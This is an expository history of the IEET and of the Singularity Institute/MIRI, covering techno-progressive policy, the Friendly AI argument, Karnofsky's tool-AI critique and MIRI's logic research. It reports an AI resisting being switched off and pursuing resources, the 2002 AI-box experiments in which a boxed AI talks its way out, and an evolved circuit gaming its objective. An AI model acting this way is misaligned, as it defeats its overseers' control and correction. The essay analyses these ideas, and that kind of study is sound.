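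Bailey's best evidence was that the social democracies Hughes admired already banned much of what transhumanists wanted. He named Germany, France, Sweden and Britain. Germany fits his claim, but Britain does not. Its fertility regulator licensed the cloning of human embryos for research in 2004. In 2015 Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which gives a baby a small amount of DNA from a second woman to prevent a serious disease, and the regulator approves each case. In the United States, which has a weaker welfare state, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since late 2015 from considering applications for the same treatment.

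As Hughes's fourth premise predicts, British voters tolerated a startling technology because a public body they trusted was in charge of it. One country cannot prove the premise, and German voters also have a strong state. But Bailey's private sphere, like Hughes's regulator, lasts only as long as a majority is willing to respect it.

### How the IEET works

Nick Bostrom co-founded the IEET in 2004 but soon had his own research institute at Oxford, and Hughes became the think tank's main figure. Hughes is its executive director and also a senior administrator at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) gives the institute's mission as being a centre for "a responsible, constructive, ethical approach to the most powerful emerging technologies".

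For most of its life the institute has been a network of writers with very few paid staff. About fifteen fellows have written hundreds of opinion pieces, articles and book chapters, which the IEET promotes. Fellows need not be transhumanists and often disagree with one another. The institute also publishes the peer-reviewed *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which started in 1998 as the WTA's journal. The philosopher Mark Walker edits it. The journal accepts papers on subjects that other journals reject as too speculative, and it charges neither readers nor authors. The Italian authorities rank it in their top class for moral philosophy, so publishing in it can help an Italian academic win promotion.

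The IEET's conferences brought in people from outside the movement. In May 2006 it held a meeting at Stanford Law School on human enhancement and human rights. In December 2013 it joined other organisations at Yale to discuss whether some animals should count as legal persons. The subject follows from Hughes's ethics, which gives rights to any being intelligent enough to be a person, human or not. The conservative lawyer Wesley J. Smith objected that raising the status of animals might lower the status of humans. American courts have so far declined to treat animals as legal persons, though not always for Smith's reason. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person with a right to freedom from unlawful detention.

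Since 2022 the IEET has moved closer to ordinary academic work. It and the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston funded a postdoctoral researcher, Alec Stubbs, to study the future of work until 2024, and then another, Cody Turner, to study AI and human thought. Turner's post includes teaching one or two courses a year, writing for the general public as well as for journals, and answering questions from the press. A third postdoctoral researcher, Cristiano Calì, works on human enhancement at the University of Turin. The IEET also set up a research hub in Turin, where its managing director, Steven Umbrello, planned work on enhancement, trustworthy AI and the ethics of quantum technologies.

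The IEET's newest work is more political. In May 2025 it launched a newsletter from what it called the Technoprogressive Hub, and Hughes now holds a weekly discussion there with Matteo McDermant, who also presents a podcast that the institute supports. On its home page, the IEET describes the aim as "building a global technoprogressive ideological current" and defining a techno-progressive approach to public policy. In summer 2026 it offered an online course in imagining techno-progressive societies.

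### Money and its limits

The IEET's most important known donor is the late Klaus Otten, whose trust began paying a bequest in 2020. By June 2024 the institute had received more than half of an expected $1 million. The bequest can be spent only on work on AI and human enhancement, which helps to explain why those became the institute's two main programmes. The payments average at least $110,000 a year, enough to pay for one or two postdoctoral researchers. MIRI spends many times as much. The IEET's progress report gives no total for its yearly income or spending, and mentions other donations only in general terms.

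The institute describes itself as a private foundation, a type of charity with stricter rules than most. US law imposes a penalty tax on nearly all spending by private foundations to influence legislation, so the IEET could not simply hire a lobbyist to promote its ideas, even if it had the money. A private foundation may still publish balanced analysis, or advise a legislative committee that makes a written request.

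### One policy in detail: automated therapy

*The Ethics of Automating Therapy* (Burley, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the IEET and the Applied Ethics Center, examined the use of chatbots in mental health care. Rates of depression and anxiety had risen sharply, especially among the young, while therapists were expensive and in many places scarce. Chatbots were cheap and available at any hour. Some helped human therapists with notes and appointments, and others offered therapy directly or posed as friends and lovers.

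The evidence that such tools help was promising but limited. An analysis of 176 randomised trials found that smartphone apps helped with anxiety and depression, with larger effects when the apps used chatbots or techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. But many chatbot studies had fewer than 100 participants. Privacy was also poor. A review of 578 mental-health apps found that 44% shared users' data with other companies.

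The paper's hardest question is about the bond between patient and therapist, which predicts how well therapy works. Users of the chatbot Wysa rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in earlier studies had rated theirs with human therapists. In another experiment, people found a human partner more supportive than a chatbot, although both followed nearly the same script. Burley and colleagues leave open whether a patient can benefit for years from a relationship with something that cannot care about them, because the technology is too new for anyone to know.

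They recommended that experiments continue, that companies protect sensitive data, and that someone continuously monitor diagnostic systems for errors and bias. They also recommended that researchers compare patients' relationships with chatbots to those with human counsellors, while watching for harm to vulnerable people. The recommendations are meant for regulators and policy-makers in general and name no agency, bill or legal standard. The paper raises but does not answer the question of whether an app that sends cheerful daily messages should have to pass a clinical trial, which is the kind of decision a regulator has to make.

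Burley and colleagues also wrongly state that the FDA had approved Woebot for postpartum depression and Wysa for depression and anxiety. The agency had only designated both as "breakthrough devices", a status that gives makers faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers while they gather evidence, but does not guarantee approval.

If the white paper had any influence, it was most likely on an FDA advisory meeting on 6 November 2025. The FDA's experts considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for a patient with major depression who refuses to see a therapist but will try software. According to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), they made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and links with ordinary care. Continuous monitoring was one of the white paper's requests.

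The overlap is weak evidence, because the FDA had older and closer sources for the same ideas. *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), an agency official's presentation to the meeting, lists therapy software that doctors could already prescribe, such as reSET for substance use disorders, which the FDA cleared in 2017. Another FDA document from the meeting summarises the rules for that class of product, which already required hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reported that the American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association both presented recommendations in person. Monitoring a medical product after sale is also standard practice, so the committee did not need a think tank to suggest it.

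State laws give mixed evidence of the white paper's influence. In 2025 Utah restricted what the suppliers of mental-health chatbots may do with users' data, in line with the paper's second recommendation. But a far better-known reason to act was the case of BetterHelp, an online therapy company that federal regulators punished in 2023 for sharing patients' data with advertisers. In August 2025 Illinois went against the first recommendation by prohibiting companies from offering therapy by AI alone. The European Union's AI Act is no better as evidence, because the exemption for therapeutic uses that the paper quotes came from a 2023 draft.

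### Work, income and the ownership of AI

Hughes expected automation to make work increasingly unnecessary. In 2002 he called for retraining, a shorter working week and a guaranteed income, and warned that unemployed people might otherwise start smashing machines. He justified the guaranteed income with an argument from the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick. Broderick argued that a company that replaces its staff with robots benefits from an economy built by centuries of other people's work, so a guaranteed income is an inheritance that belongs to everyone. The company could reply that it paid full price for its robots. Even if Broderick is right, his argument doesn't establish how much people are owed.

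Guaranteed income became a shared demand in the Technoprogressive Declaration, which Hughes and other activists issued at a conference in Paris in November 2014. They also called for public research into ageing, universal access to the resulting therapies, rights for all persons, human or not, and cooperation with groups working to reduce existential risk. The signatories wanted to join existing movements, such as those for workers, disabled people and drug-law reform, instead of starting their own party. Hughes was still giving talks about the declaration ten years later.

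By 2026 his attention had shifted from income to control of AI. A May Day newsletter from the IEET (2026) describes a talk in which he proposed treating AI as a public utility and giving everyone "universal basic compute", a guaranteed share of the computing power that AI needs. The reasoning is that a cash payment leaves its recipients dependent on whoever owns the machines, and the owners could use their wealth to gain control of the government that sets the payment. Shares of computing power would only partly solve this, because most people have little use for them and, if they can sell them, the large companies will be the obvious buyers.

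Hughes also wants governments to use more AI. He argues that a biased algorithm is easier to repair than a biased institution. An auditor can run benefits software on 10,000 invented applicants, change only their names, and count how many decisions change, which nobody can do with an office of clerks. But the auditor needs access to the software, and an undetected fault will affect every applicant in the country. The proposal therefore depends on the public control of AI that Hughes wants.

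### Catastrophic risk and apocalyptic thinking

Hughes has taken catastrophic risks seriously since 2002, when he used them as his first argument for a strong state. One of the IEET's current programmes, on global democracy and security, covers catastrophic risks to humanity and the biosphere. Hughes objects, however, to a way of thinking about those risks that he traces back to religious prophecy.

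In essays of 2008 and 2012, Hughes compared believers in the singularity to earlier movements that expected the world to end or become perfect. He argued that many of them think nothing can stop technological change, not even war, prohibition or incompetence. If so, voters and governments have no useful part to play, and only the few programmers who build the first superintelligence can decide whether it saves or destroys everyone. Hughes thought this explained the singularity's appeal to libertarians, who already expected little from governments. He called the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) the "messianic" version of the belief, and described its plan to protect humanity by building a friendly machine as magical thinking. He also feared that apocalyptic beliefs about technology would lead to violence, more likely from armed religious extremists than from programmers.

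A resemblance to religion cannot show that a prediction is false. People have often wrongly expected a plague to end the world, but plagues have still killed millions. In 2002 Hughes had conceded that believers in the singularity, unlike followers of other such movements, argued from measurable trends in computing. His criticism works better against MIRI's earlier strategy, which gave a handful of researchers a job that he thought belonged to states. MIRI now asks governments for a halt, so that part of the criticism no longer applies. Hughes also wanted to keep hopes of a transformed world. In 2012 he was looking forward to a techno-progressive movement that would promise anti-ageing medicine and a basic income for all.

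He now partly agrees with people who want AI development halted, since he too thinks that the risk is real and that only governments acting together can control it. The IEET's May 2026 newsletter recommended a forum that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI, and a podcast with a guest from the protest group PauseAI. IEET board member David Wood co-hosts the podcast.

The disagreement is over prohibition. Hughes wrote in 2002 that new technologies would most likely not be stopped, and that democrats should fight over how people use them. The newsletter applies the same reasoning to data centres. It recommends Holly Buck's essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin on why the left should democratise AI instead of fighting data centres, and says campaigners should demand cleaner, more modern energy supplies. It takes no position on whether companies should stop training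 more powerful systems.

Hughes held that enhancements "must be proven safe before being used". The same rule would keep a superintelligence out of use, much as the campaigners want, because nobody has yet proved that one would be safe. An untested drug can sit in a laboratory without hurting anyone, so it makes sense to allow the research and regulate the sale. But if a powerful AI could cause harm during training or testing, regulating only its sale would be too late. A techno-progressive who accepted that would have good reason, under Hughes's rule, to support a pause.

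### Influence on scholars, politicians and law

The IEET's clearest successes were spreading the word "technoprogressive" within the movement and supporting careers. In the WTA's 2007 survey, 16% of respondents described themselves as technoprogressive, a word almost nobody had used five years earlier, but few people outside the movement adopted it. The institute also gave three young philosophers paid work on its subjects, though another body with Otten's money might have done the same.

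Techno-progressive advocacy won some acceptance from mainstream bioethicists. Hughes (2009) argued in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, a chapter in an MIT Press collection on progressive bioethics, that policy could address their worries about safety and fair distribution without restricting people's control over their own bodies. The collection's editors were outside the movement, so their invitation is better evidence of its standing than praise from within. An example of such praise is *Transhumanism's Vital Center* (Forman, 2005), a warm review of *Citizen Cyborg* in the IEET's own journal. In 2025 UNESCO added the IEET to a database of civil-society groups working on AI ethics. The listing makes the institute easier for officials to find, but it is not evidence that any of them took its advice.

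The May 2026 newsletter names three American politicians with techno-progressive proposals, Ro Khanna (a congressman from California), Alex Bores (then running for Congress) and Jason Poulos (a candidate for the Massachusetts legislature). Between them they favoured basic income, progressive taxes, wider access to AI and public investment funds. The label came from Hughes and McDermant, and the newsletter does not claim that any of the three learned these ideas from the IEET. They could have found them elsewhere. Hughes himself says the French writer André Gorz had promoted a similar programme for decades before 2002, and the newsletter notes that OpenAI now supports a basic income too.

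No law can be traced to an IEET proposal. The institute has published far more ethical argument than legal drafting, so a legislator who liked its ideas would have had little help turning general principles into a bill. It has begun to address this by working with the London Futurists, a discussion group, on a global techno-progressive policy agenda, which they plan to draw up at a free conference in London on 19 and 20 September 2026.

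## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta in July 2000. Yudkowsky was a self-taught 20-year-old, and Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met him on the extropians' email list. They set out to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, not to warn people about one.

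### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a mind more capable than a human one had to be built before nanotechnology was developed. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to destroy humanity, probably through war, and that only such a mind could reliably prevent this. He set a deadline of 2010 for building it and preferred 2005. He admitted that neither was the most likely date, but he thought nanotechnology might come first if the work took longer.

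Yudkowsky planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. Volunteers would write the basic software and give it away. Companies would use it to make programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for better versions. A non-profit would fund the first prototype, starting with one or two full-time developers. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would later become its main donors. He expected governments to interfere, and wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI or, if that failed, evade it. He mentioned Australia and China as places where the project could move. The organisation is now called MIRI and asks governments to halt AI development.

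The founders soon dropped much of this plan. By September 2000 Yudkowsky believed a small private team could write the seed AI without a whole industry behind it. In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, but cancelled it in 2003.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

In his early writing, Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was truly right and then do it. If so, it was safe to build a superintelligence quickly, and every year of delay meant deaths that it could have prevented. In essays from 2008, he described how he lost this belief. He had started designing a benevolent AI partly as insurance, in case there was no moral truth for a machine to find. He then realised that even a machine that understood human morality perfectly would not have to follow it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research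 Institute* places the change between 2000 and 2003.

For example, improving a chess program makes it better at winning but does not give it a new aim, such as letting beginners win out of kindness. For Yudkowsky, this meant that quickly building an AI with the wrong goals would be the worst outcome, rather than the best, as he had previously thought.

The institute's mission statements changed more slowly. When it became a tax-exempt charity in 2001, its announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". Its tax returns up to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy later described the founding mission as to "help humanity prepare" for the arrival of such machines, which is much milder than the founders'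 wording. A later version, in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create "formal tools" for designing and analysing AI systems. By then the stated job was to help others build AI safely, but as late as 2012 the institute still hoped to build a superintelligence itself.

### The argument for Friendly AI

Friendly AI was the institute's name for a superintelligence designed to be good for people. The case for working on it in advance has five steps. Suppose, for example, that a company builds a machine and tells it to find as many new prime numbers as it can.

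1. A capable AI can improve itself. Once the machine programs as well as the people who wrote it, it can write a better version of itself, and that version can write a better one still. It might pass from slightly below human ability to far above it before its owners could react.
2. Its goals need not be human ones. The machine may know that people value their lives, but its only goal is to find primes.
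3. Most goals reward gaining resources. More computers find more primes, and more electricity runs more computers. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then find no primes at all. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in 2008.
4. A goal that is nearly right can still be disastrous. If the company asks for happy customers instead of primes, the machine might decide to drug them.
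5. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, because the machine would be better than people at protecting its plans. Its designers must therefore get its goals right before it becomes powerful.

The last step depends heavily on the first. If machines improved slowly over several decades, engineers could find dangerous goals in weak systems and fix them, much as they learned to build safer aircraft by studying crashes. The second and third steps also assume that the machine pursues goals in the world instead of just answering questions.

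### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide which goals the machine should have. In his 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. He did not want programmers to write down a list of values, since a list from 1700 might well have permitted slavery and a modern one probably has errors of its own.

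A town might vote to drain a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes, unaware that the marsh protects it from floods. A machine that obeyed the vote would drain the marsh, but one that followed the town's extrapolated volition would leave it alone and deal with the mosquitoes another way, because the residents would choose that if they knew about the flood risk.

One objection is that better-informed people may still disagree. Some residents might love the marsh for its birds while others would rather have houses there, even after learning more about both. Yudkowsky's answer was that the machine should hold back where wishes conflict. But the programmers would then have to decide how much agreement is enough, which is the kind of moral decision the proposal was meant to take away from them. A 60% threshold would let the machine overrule four residents in ten, while a 95% threshold would let a small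 minority block a flood defence.

### Essays, experiments and LessWrong

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the common belief that a superintelligence would be harmless if its owners kept it in a sealed computer and only exchanged text with it. He played the AI in a conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper, who could decide to let it out. Two gatekeepers released him that year and a third did so in 2005. The results suggest that a machine might escape by persuasion alone, but they are weak evidence because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and three volunteers can't show how a trained guard would behave.

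By 2003 the institute was looking for bright programmers, and Yudkowsky planned a book on rational thinking to attract them. The plan became hundreds of essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, common errors of judgement and AI. He published them first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a community site where readers could also write posts and vote on them. In 2010 he began a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which brought in many more readers.

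Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, defended this roundabout approach. He argued that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had neither, so in his view it first had to build a movement that could supply them.

The writing reached some people in mainstream AI. In an exchange with GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted the Google researcher Moshe Looks. Looks had told AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky. The leading AI textbook also had three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI. The textbook is the stronger evidence, because its authors had no stake in the institute's success and their readers were the students who would later build AI.

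### The Singularity Summits and the donors

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with help from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The 14 speakers included Max More, Nick Bostrom and both founders of the Foresight Institute, and the San Francisco Chronicle called the event a coming-out party for transhumanism. The institute repeated the Summit every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York, and the 2011 event had 25 speakers. Speakers after 2006 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, who used the 2010 event to approach Thiel for money.

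Thiel was the institute's best-known donor. In the winter of 2005 to 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, and donations in 2012 were still below $2 million. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

Tallinn valued the Summits because they spread the institute's ideas, but they also spread many others. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Neither view fits well with the belief that AI will be catastrophic unless someone solves Friendliness first, so attracting famous speakers and donors was poor evidence that the institute's main argument had persuaded anyone.

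### Karnofsky's critique

This point about Thiel and Kurzweil comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he had called the risks and benefits of AI enormous but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He attended that year's Summit to learn more. When he interviewed the institute's staff (Karnofsky, 2011), they described several projects, including a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet.

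Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012. He argued that the institute's work would probably make no difference and, if it did, would increase the danger. He had three objections to the argument for Friendly AI.

Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned the kind of machine the institute had in mind. He distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool then displays the action and its likely effects, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one but does not drive the car. Karnofsky saw no reason why very advanced AI could not work as a tool, since almost all existing software could. A tool would have no wishes, so unlike the sealed AI in Yudkowsky's experiments, it would not want to escape. People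 could use it to study the Friendliness problem and to test goals before giving them to an agent. The institute had published almost nothing on this option, and Karnofsky thought that by preparing for agents it encouraged the more dangerous design.

He also doubted that Friendliness theory could ever be reliable enough. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that a machine was Friendly. Cryptographers had spent decades proving that codes were secure, yet some of their proofs contained errors or rested on the wrong definition of security. They could publish a correction, but the designers of a superintelligence might get only one attempt.

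Finally, he thought the institute's work assumed a sudden jump to superintelligence. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

### The replies on tool AI

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a program. To decide what to display, the machine needs some measure of a good answer, and the obvious measures go wrong. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine searches for an accurate report that will lead to that result. It might tell the patient that they are certain to die. If the patient then despaired and committed suicide, the disease would be gone at no cost and the prediction would be correct.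 Asking only for plans that people can understand does not solve this, and it would also rule out many useful answers, such as a protein that cures cancer but folds in a way no human can check.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, pointing out that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver and that trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. He agreed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but thought designing one would take nearly the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more profitable, and that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

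Karnofsky had anticipated this point. He argued that a team reckless enough to release an agent for power or profit would probably ignore Friendliness theory too, so the world would need security measures against such teams more than it needed the theory. This is a strong reply to the institute's research programme, but in making it Karnofsky also conceded that tools alone would not keep people safe. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a computer administrator described how tools become agents in practice. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act on the answer, because that saved him work.

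Later developments in AI partly supported both sides. Language models began mostly as tools that answered questions, and nobody had to write their goals as a mathematical formula. Companies then let them browse the web and run code, because customers wanted finished work as well as advice.

Muehlhauser denied that the case for AI safety depended on a sudden jump in machine intelligence. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that their goals would not automatically match people's, and that the research might take decades, so it should start early. This argument is easier to defend but less urgent, and it gives donors less reason to fund the institute rather than whoever might work on the problem later.

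In the discussion of *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a reader asked why governments could not ban dangerous AI research. Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, while AI research needs only "a few computers". The reply depended on powerful AI staying cheap to develop, and the enormous data centres of the 2020s have made it partly outdated.

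### The organisation's failings and reforms

Karnofsky was just as critical of the institute itself. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted many of these complaints, especially about past management.

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's reply or reform |
|---|---|
| It had written a great deal but never made its case clearly | Muehlhauser partly agreed and promised clearer papers |
| Few impressive outsiders endorsed its arguments | It had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
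| Staff believed they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it | Muehlhauser thought they were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves |
| Staff spent most of their time on things other than AI research | It needed money and supporters before it could form a research team |
| Someone had stolen $118,803 in 2009 | Several people now checked the accounts, and it was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare for an audit |

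The theft amounted to 22% of the institute's budget that year. The board expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft, but reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers who aren't prosecuted often move on to another charity. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser had no management experience, but he read standard guides and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of whom said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute now had a donor database and a strategic plan.

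Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. A gift with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all eight billion people alive saves eight lives on average, which beats a gift of the same size that saves one life for certain. But anyone can make a gift look better by promising a large enough benefit, and donors have no way to check odds of one in a billion. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected the argument, and Karnofsky recalled that for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with the supporters.

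Karnofsky said in 2012 that he hoped the institute would either change his mind or fix its faults. Open Philanthropy, which he later led, had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. By then the institute's research and his view of AI had changed, so the grants do not show who was right in 2012.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. The Summit had presented AI alongside life extension, brain research and other futurist subjects, and was the institute's largest effort to promote transhumanism. The sale was a clear decision to stop that work, and the buyer was better suited to it.

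The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The new name emphasised research and dropped "Singularity", a word that most people associated with Kurzweil's optimism. The change is weak evidence of a break with transhumanism, because the sale had included the old name and web address, so the institute needed new ones anyway. Yudkowsky also kept his transhumanist beliefs. Years later, *Practically-A-Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described him as "one of the original weird transhumanists".

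Daily work changed more definitely. According to Open Philanthropy's (2013) record of a strategy discussion, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano was developing mathematics from a November 2012 workshop.

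## MIRI's mathematical research on AI, 2013 to 2023

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mostly on mathematics. Until 2017 its main subject was agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoning agent would decide, predict and trust its successors. It then started a second line of research, kept most of the results private, and abandoned it in 2020. The published theorems interest some logicians and game theorists, but hardly anyone who builds AI uses them.

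### The case for starting with theory

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) set out the programme. Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director the following year, and Benya Fallenstein was one of its mathematicians. They wanted an agent that would reliably pursue the goals people gave it, a way to specify good goals, and a design that let programmers correct their mistakes. Most of their open problems concerned reliability, because they saw the most work there that could begin immediately.

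MIRI's main analogy was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure by which one could. The machine lists every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards from the wins. The list is far too long for any real computer, but it defines perfect play, so programmers know what their faster methods should approximate. Nobody could write the equivalent program for a safe superintelligence, even with unlimited computing power, because nobody could say exactly what it should calculate.

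Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could fill this gap. In an experiment from 2002, an algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillator turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Such a circuit works in the laboratory but fails when those computers are off. A superintelligence might find shortcuts that its designers could not imagine, and tests would miss them in the same way.

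Engineers often build things before anyone understands them. Steam engines, for example, ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this, but argued that certain insights must come first when a mistake could cost lives. Like the argument for Friendly AI, their case is much weaker if people could survive early accidents and learn from them.

### Trusting a successor

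Suppose a machine that runs a power grid designs a more intelligent replacement. It can't check in advance what the replacement will do in every situation, because if it could, the replacement would be no more intelligent than the original. It needs a general reason to trust the replacement, much as a chess player can expect to lose to a champion without predicting the champion's moves.

The machine might reason that its replacement will act only after proving that an action is safe, that whatever the replacement proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. If both machines use the same system of proof, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the middle step. Take a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write S ⊢ φ for "S proves the sentence φ", and □φ for the sentence "S contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

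If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

In words, if a system can prove "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. For example, a system that could prove "if this system can prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could also prove the falsehood 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove that statement, so it can't prove that its own proofs are always reliable. Kurt Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency is a special case.

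In the power grid example, let φ be the statement "switching off line 7 is safe". To trust the replacement about line 7, the original machine must prove that if the replacement can prove φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, the original can prove this only if it can already prove φ. It would therefore have to approve every action in advance, which delegating to the replacement was meant to avoid. MIRI named this problem the Löbian obstacle. The original could give its replacement a weaker set of axioms that it can prove reliable, but then each later successor would need still weaker axioms.

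Real machines will reason mostly with probabilities instead of proofs, so the obstacle might not matter in practice. Soares and Fallenstein replied that an AI might still require something close to proof before taking a step as dangerous as replacing itself, and that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. But people hand over control of power stations and armies without proving anything about their successors' reasoning. The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but it does not show how much certainty a safe machine would need.

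### FairBot

Löb's theorem is also useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by defecting, so two selfish players end up with $1 each.

Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs that can read each other's code. If each program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, adding a single comment to one copy would end the cooperation. If each program instead simulated the other, the simulations would never end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a better program, FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds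 a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots must cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection seems equally possible because each one's move depends on a proof about the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. Suppose there were a proof of "A and B". Both programs would then have the proof they need, and both would cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
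3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the programs' code and elementary logic, so the formal system can prove them.
4. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. The system therefore proves "A and B".
5. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The result depends on which proof the programs search for. If each defected upon finding a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, then by the same argument both would defect.

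FairBot never gets the worst payoff as long as its axioms are sound, because it cooperates only with an opponent that provably cooperates. It can also cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets $2 when it could have got $3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

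The idealised FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the MIRI researcher Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Two FairBots that look only at proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Each program must still be able to prove things about the other's behaviour. This is possible for programs of a few lines, but nobody knows how to do it for a modern language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

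### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would never be unsure about a digit of pi, because the definition of pi determines every digit. A real reasoner who has not calculated a digit far along in the expansion should give each possible value a probability of about 10%. Before 2016 nobody had a satisfactory general theory of such probabilities.

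*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or disproved. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a theorem prover outputs new results, and trading programs buy and sell shares. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The limit on losses excludes traders that double their stake after every loss, which eventually wins for anyone with unlimited credit.

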